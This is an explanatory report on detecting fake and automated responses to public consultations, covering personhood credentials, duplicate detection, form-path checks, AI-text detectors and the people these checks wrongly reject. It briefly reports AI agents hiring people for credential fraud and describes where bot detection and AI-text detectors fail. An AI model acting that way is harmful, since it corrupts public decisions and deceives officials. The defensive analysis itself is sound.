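The credential would catch Tom's second comment unless his brother lent him a phone. It contains no name, so Tom could still sign his one response with his brother's name. It also doesn't show whether a chatbot wrote the text, which suits Maria. The man with failing eyesight could let his AI agent use his credential, and the council would accept one response from the agent. Adler and colleagues intend the credential to be used this way, to show that an agent acts for a real person.

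They also cite the 2017 net neutrality consultation as an example, but they describe all of the nearly 18 million fake comments as "bot-generated", when marketing firms filed almost half of them under real people's names. Credentials would have stopped both the student and the firms, because neither had a separate private key for each comment. Credentials would not have stopped the industry's campaign as originally planned, which was to offer real people rewards for agreeing to comment.

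The limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately, so a council that accepts credentials from three issuers lets a determined person respond three times. Porcelli gives the general rule that a person's maximum is the sum of the limits of all the issuers a site accepts. Adler and colleagues prefer multiple issuers to a single one because people can choose whom to trust. That is reasonable for a social network, where a person with three accounts does little damage. Duplicate responses matter more in a close consultation where officials count them, since the people who bother to enrol three times are likely to be those with the strongest views.

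Someone who replaces a lost phone could respond twice. If Maria loses hers, the issuer cancels her old public key and adds a new one. Her new private key gives a different n, so the council couldn't tell that she had already responded. She could also respond twice by having her iris code erased and registering with World again. The council can prevent this by accepting only keys that were on the list when the consultation opened, but it would then turn away people who enrolled or replaced a phone later. This rule also weakens World's argument against erasure, because someone who erased their code and registered again couldn't use the new registration to answer the same consultation twice, as long as World also removed the old key.

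Nobody runs such a system for consultations on a large scale. The closest government example Adler and colleagues found is British Columbia, which issues its residents a similar credential. Many of the parts exist separately, as the European wallet shows, but nobody has yet combined them.

### Sold credentials, powerful issuers and lost anonymity

The most serious objection is that people will sell or rent their credentials, as many did in Idena. Porcelli argues that if each person can appear only once on each site, a seller can sell only that one appearance. Adler and colleagues would add expiry dates and regular checks that the original holder still has the credential. Cryptographers have also designed credentials that would let a buyer steal the seller's secret, which should discourage selling, but these designs remain theoretical.

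The reply is right about the arithmetic, but whether that is enough depends on what people charge for the use of their credentials. Porcelli cites research on a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud, at a median of $25. At that price, 100,000 responses would cost $2.5 million, compared with about $10,000 for text-message codes. The price could be much lower in a consultation, because someone who never meant to respond loses nothing by selling. In 2017 the marketing firms had counted on small rewards to win people over. Credentials would force a cheat to recruit real people instead of inventing them, which costs more and creates thousands of witnesses. They would not stop an industry with a few million dollars to spend.

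Coercion is harder to quantify. A landlord or an employer could stand over people while they respond, and has more reason to do so if officials will count the response than if they might ignore it. The nullifier offers a partial remedy, because the council can let a later response with the same n replace the earlier one. A worker could then change the answer at home, unless the employer has kept their phone.

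Issuers would also gain power. A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist, and because nobody can link responses to credentials, the council could not identify the fake responses afterwards. A hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics. Porcelli notes that a state can stop a wallet holder from getting new proofs by revoking their identity data. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits, open-source software and a choice of issuers. Publishing the list of keys would also help, because 75,000 keys in a town of 60,000 people would suggest that some were fake. Offering a choice of issuers, however, could again let one person submit several responses. A government consulting on its own policy has an interest in the result, so the best compromise may be a single issuer that the government doesn't control, if people can agree on one.

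Finally, people could lose their anonymity even if the cryptography works. The credential hides who Maria is, but her internet address and browser may still identify her. Porcelli adds that in systems where the phone fetches proofs from the issuer, someone who fetches one just before responding could be identified from the timing if the issuer and the website shared their records. Adler and colleagues accept that people may also keep quiet because they fear that a link exists. The worker who wants to report her chemical plant, for example, would have to trust mathematics she can't check.

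They suggest making credentials optional for the basic service, but warn that others may then discount people who don't use them. This is less of a problem for a consultation than for a social network, because the agency can read every comment for its evidence and count only those that come with a credential. The worker at the chemical plant could then send her evidence without a credential.

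## Looking for fakes among submissions already received

No large consultation yet uses personhood credentials, so an organiser usually receives thousands of responses with little idea who sent them. Screening means searching those responses for fakes. The analyst can use the answers and, if the organiser kept a log, each response's arrival time, the internet address it came from and the route the respondent took through the form.

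It makes sense to run the easy, clear-cut tests first and leave the more disputable ones until later. The order would be exact duplicates, near-duplicates, timing and network addresses, impossible paths through the form, names and contact details, and finally an AI-text detector, though honest people can fail any of these tests.

### Copies and near-copies

To find exact duplicates, software ignores capital letters and extra spaces, turns each response into a short fingerprint and groups responses with matching fingerprints. Some matches are accidents, such as when someone clicks "Submit" twice because the page is slow. Many more are mass comments from supporters of a charity or company, each of whom meant to send one. The analyst should read the text once and record how many copies came in, without yet treating any of them as fake.

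Matching tick-box answers can be weak evidence of fakes. Three questions with three options each allow only 27 different responses, so if 1,000 honest people answer them, nearly everybody will match somebody else.

Near-duplicates are texts that differ by a few words. A common way to find them is to break each text into overlapping runs of three words, then divide the number of runs two texts share by the number of distinct runs across both. This score, the Jaccard similarity, is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no run in common. If two 100-word letters differ by one word in the middle, they share 95 runs out of 101, a similarity of 0.94. "Please keep the number 12 bus" and "Please keep the number 14 bus" also differ by one word, but they share only two runs out of six, a similarity of 0.33. The analyst therefore needs different cut-offs for long and short comments.

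Software can also compare meaning by using a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar content get similar numbers. This catches a letter that someone has reworded throughout, but it also groups strangers who happen to agree. If 40 residents each write that closing Maria's street will send lorries past the school, the software will group their submissions.

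### Timing, addresses and the path through the form

A script can send hundreds of responses a minute, but honest people also respond in large numbers at once, after a television programme or a newsletter or just before the deadline. Simple statistics make these surges look more suspicious than they are. In 2026 the US government consulted on a rule about how transgender people record their sex on firearm paperwork. Raw Story's *MAGA fan caught running a massive — and 'clearly fraudulent' — anti-trans bot campaign* (2026) relays a report that comments rose from about 1,000 a day to over 1,800 as the consultation closed, in a pattern that an anonymous reviewer called "clearly fraudulent". People share links and face the same deadline, so they don't decide independently when to comment. If they did, daily totals would typically differ from 1,000 by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), and 1,800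 would be practically impossible.

The same report had better evidence in the texts, which experts thought were too similar to have arisen by chance. That similarity suggests a common source, though a campaign's standard letter would also produce it.

Many responses from one internet address may come from one machine, but they may also come from different people at a university, hospital or library, or from customers of a mobile phone company that puts thousands of people behind a single address.

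The strongest evidence of fakes can come from answers that the form shouldn't allow. Many forms show different questions to different people, so that anyone who ticks "organisation" has to name it and anyone who ticks "individual" has to give their age. A script that sends data straight to the server may answer both questions or skip a compulsory one, which somebody filling in the form by hand normally can't do. The same patterns can appear innocently if a respondent changes "organisation" to "individual" and the server keeps the old answer, if staff enter paper responses by another route, or if the organiser altered a question after the launch. The analyst can look for such faults by filling in the form in odd ways and checking what the server stores. Looking for impossible answers won't catch an AI agent that works through the form page by page in a browser.

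### Names and contact details

Whether an address exists is only weak evidence of whether the respondent is real. Real people mistype their postcodes, change their surnames or share an inbox, and the worker at the chemical plant may have good reason to use a false name. Fake responses can also use real addresses, as the stolen names of 2017 showed. Organisers can learn more by writing to a sample of the people named and asking whether they sent the response, but only if they collected contact details.

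The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (2024) reports that when Ireland's Department of Health consulted on tobacco and vaping in the winter of 2023–24, members of the public complained that a vaping company was offering customers vouchers and discounts for taking part. Some said that shop staff had submitted answers for them, and that they hadn't known in advance what the consultation was or what the staff had answered. The department excluded one response at the request of the person concerned. Otherwise it could not identify any of the 15,821 responses as fraudulent. It accepted that people lived in Ireland if they ticked "resident of Ireland", although a US lobbying group with links to the tobacco industry had publicised the consultation.

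Responses like these would also pass most of the earlier tests, because a shop assistant fills in the form by hand, at a plausible speed, for a real customer.

### The UK smoking and vaping consultation, 2023

The British consultation on a "smokefree generation" and youth vaping had the opposite problem, a very large number of crude fakes. It ran for eight weeks from 12 October 2023. The update history of the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping* (2023) shows that on 16 October officials added "IP address" (the respondent's internet address) to the personal information listed in the privacy notice. The history gives no reason, but officials may have noticed suspicious traffic or realised that they would need the addresses for screening. An organiser who expects to use addresses should say so before the launch.

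The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that officials received 118,756 responses and analysed 27,921 of them. They treated a response as fraudulent if its data was "incompatible with the survey flow followed by genuine respondents" who filled in the form by hand. Many of these responses were also duplicated many times and arrived at high frequency from a small number of internet addresses. On this basis, officials excluded the other 90,835 responses, which they described as "unambiguously" the work of automated programs.

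The path through the form was the deciding evidence, and the copying and the bursts were rightly treated as support. None of the form's 27 free-text boxes was compulsory, and people could skip nearly all the other questions. An honest person who cared only about disposable vapes could have answered just the question on those, and thousands of such people would have sent identical responses. Officials have not said which feature of the data was impossible for someone using the form.

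In October 2026, Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath published a study in *Tobacco Control* of the flagged responses. They found that if officials had counted every response, 81.3% would have appeared to oppose restrictions on the sale and supply of disposable vapes. Without the flagged responses, 79.6% supported the restrictions.

Maani and Gilmore could not check the flags. Bot Mutiny reports that they first asked for all the responses under the Freedom of Information Act, and the department refused because of the cost. They then asked for only the responses it had identified as coming from bots, and it refused again, citing exemptions for national security and law enforcement to protect metadata and demographic data. When they asked for the content alone, it released a summary table and a data file, which showed what the flagged responses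 contained but not the timings, addresses or paths used to flag them. A department has some reason to keep such details from future attackers, but the public then has to trust its classification without being able to check it.

Wrongly flagged responses probably didn't change the result. The two percentages are consistent if about 27,000 of the remaining respondents answered the question, which would mean supporters outnumbered opponents by roughly 16,600. Nearly all the flagged responses were on the opposing side, so about 18% of them would have to be from real people to erase that lead. The officials' rule would have to be very bad to make that many mistakes.

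Among the responses that officials kept, 51% opposed restricting vape flavours and 47% were in favour, so the screening did not simply remove people who disagreed with the government. But as Maani told the Guardian, "what we can't catch, we don't know about", and the remaining responses may still include fakes that behaved more like people.

Nobody has identified the sender. Maani and Gilmore thought the pattern suggested a coordinated campaign, consistent with the tobacco industry's past efforts to sway consultations, but said the evidence did not allow them to attribute it to anyone. As an example of those efforts, they cited an earlier British consultation on plain cigarette packaging, in which 665,989 of 668,433 responses came through campaigns. Real people may well have chosen to send those responses, so the example shows a motive for flooding a consultation but is weak evidence of who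 ran a script in 2023.

The study does not state what technology produced the flagged responses, as Bot Mutiny points out, and the University of Bath called them only "bot-generated". The press nevertheless attributed them to AI. *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* (Bowthorpe, 2026), on a doctors' news site, says that "artificial intelligence bots" created them, and *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026), a blog post by a Welsh councillor, quotes the Mirror's phrase "AI robots". Every flagged response consisted of ticked boxes, and a simple script can tick the same three boxes 90,000 times. Somebody may have used a chatbot to write that script, but there is no evidence of it. An AI agent filling in the form like a person is unlikely to have left data that the form could not produce.

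### AI-text detectors

A text detector would have been useless in the British case because the fakes contained no text. When submissions do contain text, the detector should still be the last check, because it would flag Maria.

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. They run it through a language model, which estimates the probability of each word given the words before it, and combine the results into a score called perplexity:

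perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th word and n is the number of words. If the model gives each of four words a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. If the last word instead has a probability of 1/64, the perplexity rises to about 4.8. Language models tend to choose likely words, so a low perplexity suggests that a model wrote the text. But people write predictably too when they use legal phrases, copy wording from the consultation document or give a stock answer. The method also misjudges some groups of writers more often than others.

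Most commercial detectors are classifiers trained on large numbers of human and machine texts. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes pairing human texts with AI versions on the same topic and of similar length, so that the software would learn differences in style rather than subject.

The mathematics sets a limit on any detector. Suppose TV is the total variation distance between human and AI writing, a measure that is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that

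AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

where AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one. Guessing achieves 0.5. If TV is 0.2, no detector can do better than 0.68, and if TV is 0.9 the ceiling is 0.995. Each additional word gives the detector a little more evidence, so the distance is smaller for short texts, and many consultation answers are one or two sentences long.

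*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and one open-source detector on material such as reviews, news articles and résumés, and the commercial ones did better. Pangram's rates of flagging human text as AI and of missing AI text were both close to zero, even on passages of 50 words or fewer and on texts altered by tools meant to disguise AI writing. Only Pangram could keep false alarms to one human text in 200 without missing much of the AI text.

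Edited text is much harder to classify. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had language models polish human writing to different degrees and ran the results through twelve detectors. The detectors often flagged texts that the models had barely changed and struggled to tell light editing from heavy. Better software may improve on this, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't suit a text that a person wrote and a chatbot corrected.

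Neither test used answers to a government's questions, and AI companies have since replaced the 2025 models several times. An organiser who wants to rely on a detector should first try it on comments from before 2020, which people almost certainly wrote, and on AI-written answers to the consultation's questions.

### Human judges

Reading the comments is no substitute for these tests. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* describes a 2019 experiment in which Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used a language model to write comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. His program submitted 1,001 comments to the federal website and stopped once they made up more than half of the total. He then told the agency and withdrew them. When he asked people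 to tell some of these comments from ones that humans had written, they were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

Each of Weiss's comments had its own wording, so a search for copies would have found little. He generated them three years before ChatGPT, with a model that wrote much worse than today's.

Since then, some readers have improved as well. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports a test in which people who often used language models for writing judged 300 articles. Five of them judged each article, and the majority verdict was wrong on only one. Articles give readers much more text to judge than a three-line consultation comment does, and few policy teams can have five experts read every submission. But a few such readers could check a sample of the submissions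 that software flags.

### When a large, one-sided response looks suspicious

Organisers also get suspicious when a consultation draws far more responses than usual and nearly all of them oppose the plan, but neither fact is evidence of fraud. People who are content have less reason to write than people who stand to lose something, whose associations will also encourage them to respond.

A European Commission consultation on tobacco tax in the autumn of 2025 led to a long argument about detecting fake submissions. This consultation was separate from the 2026 one in which customers used the Philip Morris tool. The plan under consultation would raise the minimum duty on 1,000 cigarettes from €90 to €215 and introduce harmonised taxes on e-cigarettes. The Commission received 18,480 responses, most of them against the plan.

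Impact Unfiltered, a group that investigates tobacco lobbying, concluded that people linked to the industry had automatically generated about half of the responses to a consultation on revising the tobacco taxation directive. *A public consultation on the revision of the tobacco taxation directive* (2025), by the French campaign group the National Committee Against Smoking, sets out the evidence. Turnout was almost nine times the average, and nearly 8,000 responses argued that higher taxes would encourage illicit trade. Laurent Huber, director of Action on Smoking and Health in the US, added that thousands of people had made this argument anonymously and during office hours.

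The Commission itself claimed less. At a seminar in January 2026, David Boublil of its tax department said that some contributions had "probably" been coordinated and were "not necessarily representative of individual opinions" (Ressese, 2026, *Health groups*). He did not mention bots in the remarks Ressese quotes.

Sceptics took this as an attempt to dismiss people who disagreed. The trade site Vaping Post accused Brussels of assuming that too many objections must mean manipulation. The head of a European tobacco industry association, UNITAB, told Ressese that cooperatives and professional bodies normally help their members respond. The Critic's *Disengaging from the stakeholders* argues that 18,480 is a small number when the taxes would affect tens of millions of people, and that a professional bot operation would have produced many more. It also describes a rival analysis by Clearing the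 Air, a harm reduction website, which found very little repeated text, no suspicious surges and only 133 responses from copy-and-paste campaigns. According to the same analysis, such campaigns by large NGOs supplied 99.9% of the 473,461 responses to a 2021 EU consultation on corporate governance.

The sceptics are right that high turnout is weak evidence of fakery, as the 4.6 million replies about changing the clocks show. A shared argument is also weak evidence, since a tobacconist could easily think "this will help smugglers". Replies sent during office hours fit shopkeepers at work, or paid staff, better than bots, because a script can run at any time.

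The text of the responses might resolve more of the dispute, but the two sides describe it differently. According to The Critic, Clearing the Air found the phrases "harm reduction" and "illicit trade" in fewer than 1,500 responses each, while Impact Unfiltered had counted more than 6,000. The counts may differ because one side counted an argument in any wording or language and the other counted an exact phrase. *Patterns of influence in EU tobacco tax directive consultation* (2026), a conference abstract from the University of Bath, also contradicts Clearing the Air. It covers 18,477 of the responses and reports multiple large groups of near-identical ones, especially from countries with active tobacco or nicotine lobbies, but gives no counts.

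Neither camp is neutral. According to The Critic, Impact Unfiltered seems to have only two employees, both of whom had done an internship partly funded by the anti-smoking philanthropist Michael Bloomberg. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Consumer Choice Center*, Clearing the Air belongs to a consultancy that takes money from the Consumer Choice Center, a lobby group, and Eunews (2026) lists it among the organisations that ran campaigns in the Commission's 2026 consultation. But the responses are public, so anyone can count the near-identical ones and publish the method and cut-off.

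Even an agreed count would show only how much coordination there was. Finding out whether software submitted the responses would mean checking the addresses and paths through the form, as British officials did, and only the Commission has those records. Respondents had to sign in with two-factor verification, which makes a crude script less likely. TAPA EMEA, a supply-chain security association that took part, told Ressese that the Commission should have to present "clear and convincing evidence". That seems fair, since the Commission raised the suspicion.

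The British evidence was also of a better kind, because an impossible path through the form has nothing to do with which side the respondent took. Turnout, favourite arguments and one-sidedness all depend on the opinions expressed, so people who screen by them will mostly reject their opponents. An organiser can guard against this by hiding the answers from the analyst who flags responses.

According to Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects ‘Coordinated’ Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback*, somebody is believed to have filed fake responses in the names of public health experts in the final hours of the EU consultation. The Commission could easily check this by writing to those experts.

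## Which real people are wrongly rejected

A check can reject one side more often than the other even when the analyst can't see people's answers. The people who fail it often have something in common, such as poor eyesight, a cheap phone or a second language, and that may also affect what they think of the proposal.

Some people try to respond but fail a check, while others see its requirements and never try. Researchers have studied the people who fail in some detail, though mostly in schools, surveys and identity checks rather than consultations. They know much less about the people who never try, who usually leave no record.

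### Puzzles and codes

People who can't see the screen can't solve a CAPTCHA that asks them to pick out pictures of buses. CAPTCHA companies offer them a recording to type out instead, often with noise added to confuse machines. Many blind people use a screen reader, software that reads the page aloud. *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results*, from the American accessibility organisation WebAIM, covers 1,539 responses collected in December 2023 and January 2024. Respondents ranked CAPTCHAs as the most problematic thing on the web, ahead of faulty menus and links that make no sense, according to a summary by the University of Rochester. The sample was not random, so the ranking doesn't show how many blind people a CAPTCHA stops.

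Experiments give some idea of how often CAPTCHAs reject real people. *Moravec's Paradox* (2025) cites an older study in which blind people solved a popular audio CAPTCHA about 46% of the time and needed over a minute. In another study, 89 blind participants tried several types and solved 43%. Searles and colleagues tested general participants, who solved 81% of reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles.

*Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a newer study, tested seven audio CAPTCHAs on 63 people, 36 of them visually impaired. Three people tried each puzzle, and the researchers recorded the worst result. All three solved 23% of Google's puzzles at the first attempt, while at least one person needed more than three attempts on 17%. Individuals would succeed more often than the 23% suggests, since if each person had a 62% chance of solving a puzzle at the first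 attempt, all three would do so about 24% of the time. The researchers did not report results for blind and sighted people separately, so their figures show that audio puzzles are hard but not how much harder they are for blind people. Everybody solved one company's puzzles at the first attempt, but those were spoken numbers with no background noise, which are presumably easy for software too.

Text-message codes can also exclude real people. *Broken Access* (2026) found that some screen readers could not read out one-time codes, sometimes because the software displaying the code prevented it. Others read out instructions while the user was trying to complete another step. An organiser who accepts one response per phone number would also reject the second person in a household that shares a phone, just as the Commission's email rule would have dropped one member of a couple. There seem to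 be no good figures on how often this happens, or on people who lose access to a prepaid number.

Blind people also have a reason to use the tools that make a visitor look like a bot. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results*, from July and August 2026, 40.6% of 1,780 respondents said they commonly used AI for guidance with online tasks. Getting guidance is different from letting an agent fill in the form, but the man with failing eyesight who asks his agent to object to the bus cuts is probably not rare.

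### Shared internet addresses

Internet providers ran short of IP addresses years ago, so they make customers share them, usually without the customers knowing. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, trained software to recognise shared addresses in the traffic of Cloudflare, the company that makes Turnstile. They found that Cloudflare's customers limited traffic from shared addresses three times as often as traffic from other addresses. Yet on average 7% of requests from shared addresses looked automated, compared with 13.1% from the others.

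Cloudflare's bot detection treated both kinds of address alike, they wrote, and the likely cause was the rules that website owners set. Cloudflare sells that bot detection, so it has an interest in this explanation, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose a council accepts five responses an hour from each address. If 20 customers of one mobile network share an address and respond in the hour after a local news report, the server will turn 15 of them away.

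Address sharing is most common in Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, because organisations in North America and Europe took most of the addresses early on. A worldwide consultation with a strict rate limit would therefore reject more people from poorer countries. Mobile networks also share addresses heavily, so in a European town the limit would mostly affect people who have a phone but no home broadband. People who choose to use a VPN, a service that hides their own address behind a shared one, face the same risk, and the worker at the chemical plant might well be one of them.

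### Identity documents

The number of people with no official proof of identity fell from more than a billion in 2017 to about 800 million in 2025, according to World Bank figures in Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*. Many of them are children, who would seldom answer a consultation. More people lack an identity they can use online. An earlier edition of the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset* counted at least 1.1 billion people with no digital record of their identity. *Global Progress in Identification*, a summary from the United Nations regional commission ESCAP, reports that 2.9 billion people, more than a third of the world's population, have no digital ID for remote transactions.

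ESCAP reports that women, rural people and the less educated are the worst affected by a lack of identity documents. In low-income countries in 2018, over 45% of women lacked official proof of identity, compared with 30% of men (ESCAP's *World Bank publishes 2018 ID4D Global Dataset*).

These figures matter to a body that consults people worldwide but are of little use to a city council. The council needs to know which of its residents lack the document it plans to ask for. If it accepts only passports, for example, it will exclude residents who have no passport because they have never travelled abroad.

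### Face matching

In remote identity proofing, a person photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and software checks whether the document is genuine, the faces match and a live person is present. The GSA tested five commercial products between August 2023 and April 2024. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analysed the results for the 3,991 people who tried all five on their own phones.

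The best product wrongly rejected 10.5% of genuine users. Three others rejected 14.3%, 14.6% and 15.8%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. At the best product's rate, a council with 3,000 genuine respondents would turn away about 315 of them.

The researchers treated a product as unequal if its rejection rate for any group fell outside a margin around its average. The product that rejected 15.8% overall had a margin of 5.5 points, and its rates for Black participants and for people with darker skin were above the 21.3% upper limit. Another product rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than others. The other three had no recorded disadvantage for any group, but margins this wide can hide real differences. Two of those three, and the product that favoured Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected people with darker skin at rates close to the upper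 limit.

The study was harsher than real use because participants did not learn whether they had passed and so could not try again. But it was also more lenient because the researchers excluded everyone who gave up partway through, and those people were probably less comfortable with the technology.

A buyer can't use these results to avoid the worst product, because the researchers gave the vendors code names. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reports that a privacy document for the study listed six companies, including TransUnion, Socure and Jumio, but does not match them to the results.

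Vendors may instead point to tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which reports the errors of face-matching algorithms by age, gender and country of origin. Three of the five products used algorithms that NIST had tested. But NIST runs the algorithms on existing visa, border and police photographs, and doesn't test the document check, the check for a live person, or whether someone with an old phone in poor light can take a usable picture. The GSA's questions for further analysis included which step rejected the most people and whether owners of newer or more expensive phones did better.

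NIST also measures how often an algorithm mistakes one person for another, the error that makes a proof-of-personhood scheme refuse real newcomers. If software confuses the faces of one group more often than others, the scheme could be more likely to refuse members of that group even when they pass the selfie check.

### AI-text detectors

The best-known evidence of bias in these detectors is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tested seven detectors on human-written essays for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors classed more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-written but made almost no mistakes on the eighth-graders' essays, according to the chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025)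 that reprints the study. The misclassified essays tended to have low perplexity.

That study covered only 179 essays, and its detectors are now out of date. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025), one of the much larger studies since then, tested 16 publicly available detectors on 41,743 essays by American school students, including 10,664 by English learners. Most detectors flagged the learners' essays as machine-written more often, but the effect was usually small. It mainly affected learners who weren't white. Seven detectors flagged them at a significantly higher rate, while only one did so for white learners, although there were far fewer white learners, which makes a difference harder to detect. The more accurate detectors tended to be less biased.

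In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) used 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers, each with a version that a human editor had corrected. On the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, 13 free detectors had false positive rates ranging from 0% to 100%. Editing lowered the rate for some detectors, in one case from 16.7% to 7.6%, and raised it for others, in one case from 25.2% to 31.6%. A consultation team that picks a free detector without testing it might flag nearly every academic who responds in a second language, or none of them.

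The leading commercial detectors do much better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) covers 7,462 applications to an American master's programme from 2020 to 2025, each with at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. Among people who applied before ChatGPT, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.8% of applicants and Pangram for 0.3%. The researchers found no sign that either rate was higher for international applicants. GPTZero also reports that its latest version made no mistakes on the 91 TOEFL essays from the 2023 study. However, the company ran this test itself on a well-known set of essays, and a detector with a true error rate of about 3% could also make no mistakes on 91 essays.

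Researchers disagree about which kinds of human writing AI detectors flag most. *BAID* (2025) found that detectors did worst on dialect and informal English, while *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found the most false alarms on formal, typical prose and hardly any on dialect or non-native English. In the 2026 study, eight detectors were set to flag 5% of informal human writing. The four strongest then flagged between 71% and 98% of a set of formal essays by native speakers, and the other four flagged between 2% and 12%. An organiser who sets a detector's cut-off using casual comments could therefore wrongly flag formal letters from real people.

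Chambers and Kelley (2026, *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*) ran a free AI detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts to test a common complaint among autistic people, that their writing is mistaken for AI. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of comparable posts from elsewhere. After adjusting for length and style, the odds of being flagged were still 25% higher for posts from the autism forums. The detector dates from 2019, and the researchers could only guess who was autistic from where people posted.

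*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) suggests that the studies conflict partly because researchers usually look for unfairness by type of writer, while the language, genre and amount of text also vary from one test to the next. A council therefore can't apply an error rate from student essays to three-line comments about a street.

For a consultation, though, errors on purely human text may be the smaller problem. By 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants in Isley and colleagues' study, compared with 38.6% of domestic ones. If the detector was about as accurate as before, most of those flags were correct, and international applicants used AI more. The programme had banned AI, so it could fairly object. A council that hasn't banned AI has no such reason. If it drops every flagged comment, it will reject a far larger share of second-language writers,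 such as Maria, than of native speakers, even with a detector that makes no mistakes.

People who use AI only for light editing may also be wrongly rejected. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64–80% of published abstracts after light editing by AI, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. It warns that this most affects English learners who use AI to translate.

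Officials may accept a real person's comment but take it less seriously because they suspect AI wrote it. In a study by Isley and colleagues, admissions officers who had no AI detector gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality.

### Attention checks in surveys

Researchers who use survey panels often include an attention check, such as a question that tells people to tick "strongly agree" to show they are reading, and remove those who fail. The check catches poorly written scripts but also people who are tired, distracted or confused.

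Rettig and Blom (2024) found that attention varied with age, gender, education, panel experience and device, and concluded that removing inattentive respondents would probably bias the remaining sample. YouGov, a polling company, found that removing a line break from an attention check significantly improved the pass rate on small screens, so the survey had been rejecting some people because of their screen size. In that survey 61% of respondents had used a phone, and phone users tend to be younger, poorer and less educated than people who answer on a computer.

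However, Li (2022) compared responses to a survey after the 2018 US election with official records and found that, for every type of attention check, the people who failed had answered less accurately. Researchers therefore have to decide whether keeping these people's wrong answers does more harm than removing them, which can distort the mix of people in the sample. A consultation that collects comments has less reason to use attention checks, since someone who skims the questions may still know what is wrong with a bus route.

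### People who never try

Most of the evidence on deterrence concerns people who started a check and then quit. In the follow-up by Searles and colleagues, 30% of the people who began a paid series of CAPTCHAs did not finish it. *Moravec's Paradox* reports that many of the 89 blind participants became frustrated or gave up. Some participants in the GSA's face-matching study also dropped out, for technical or personal reasons.

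None of these studies could include people who closed the page when they read that a council wanted a face scan, or people who never started because they knew they lacked the right document.

A check's reported rejection rate leaves out people who quit when they see it. Suppose 10,000 people open a form, 1,500 leave when they see the check, and the software rejects 1% of the remaining 8,500. The organiser would report 85 rejections, but the consultation may have lost as many as 1,585 people because of the check. Some of the 1,500 would have left anyway, and the organiser can't tell how many without a version of the form that has no check.

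### When unequal rejection changes the result

Suppose two groups of 10,000 people each respond to a proposal. In the first group 70% support it and in the second 30%, so overall support is 50%. A check then wrongly rejects 2% of the first group and 20% of the second.

- The first group has 9,800 responses left, of which 6,860 are in favour.
- The second has 8,000 left, of which 2,400 are in favour.
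- Measured support is 9,260 out of 17,800, or 52.0%.

A two-point shift changes the outcome only in a close contest. If the groups had supported the proposal at 69% and 29%, true support would have been 49% and measured support 51.0%, so the check would have turned a defeat into a win.

For two groups of equal size, with support s₁ and s₂ and rejection rates r₁ and r₂, the shift in measured support is

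(s₁ − s₂)(r₂ − r₁) / (2(2 − r₁ − r₂))

The shift depends on the gap in opinion multiplied by the gap in rejection rates, so it is zero if either gap is zero. If the check rejects 20% of both groups, measured support stays at 50%, although 4,000 people are excluded. If both groups support the proposal at 50% and the rejection rates are 2% and 20% as before, measured support is also 50%, although the check excludes 200 people from one group and 2,000 from the other. An organiser who looks only at the result would miss these rejections.

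Larger gaps in rejection rates shift the result more. If a council dropped flagged comments at the rates Isley and colleagues found, 38.6% for one group and 69.3% for the other, and support was 70% in the first group and 30% in the second, overall support would come out as 56.7%. This overstates the risk, because those rates count applicants with at least one flagged essay out of five or more, and a person who submits a single comment is less likely to be flagged. Still, an accurate detector could distort a count more than the face scan or the CAPTCHA in the earlier studies.

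The two gaps may also have the same cause. Suppose the council's plan for Maria's street removes the kerbs, which many blind people use to find the edge of the pavement. Being blind would make residents likely both to oppose the plan and to fail the CAPTCHA. If 10,000 people respond, half of them in favour, and the check turns away 50 blind opponents, support rises only from 50% to 50.3%. But the council does not hear from people who could have warned it that someone might get hurt.

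### The cost of having no check

Defenders of checks reasonably reply that having no check silences people too. If British officials had counted every response to the vaping consultation, responses generated by a script would have outweighed those from real people.

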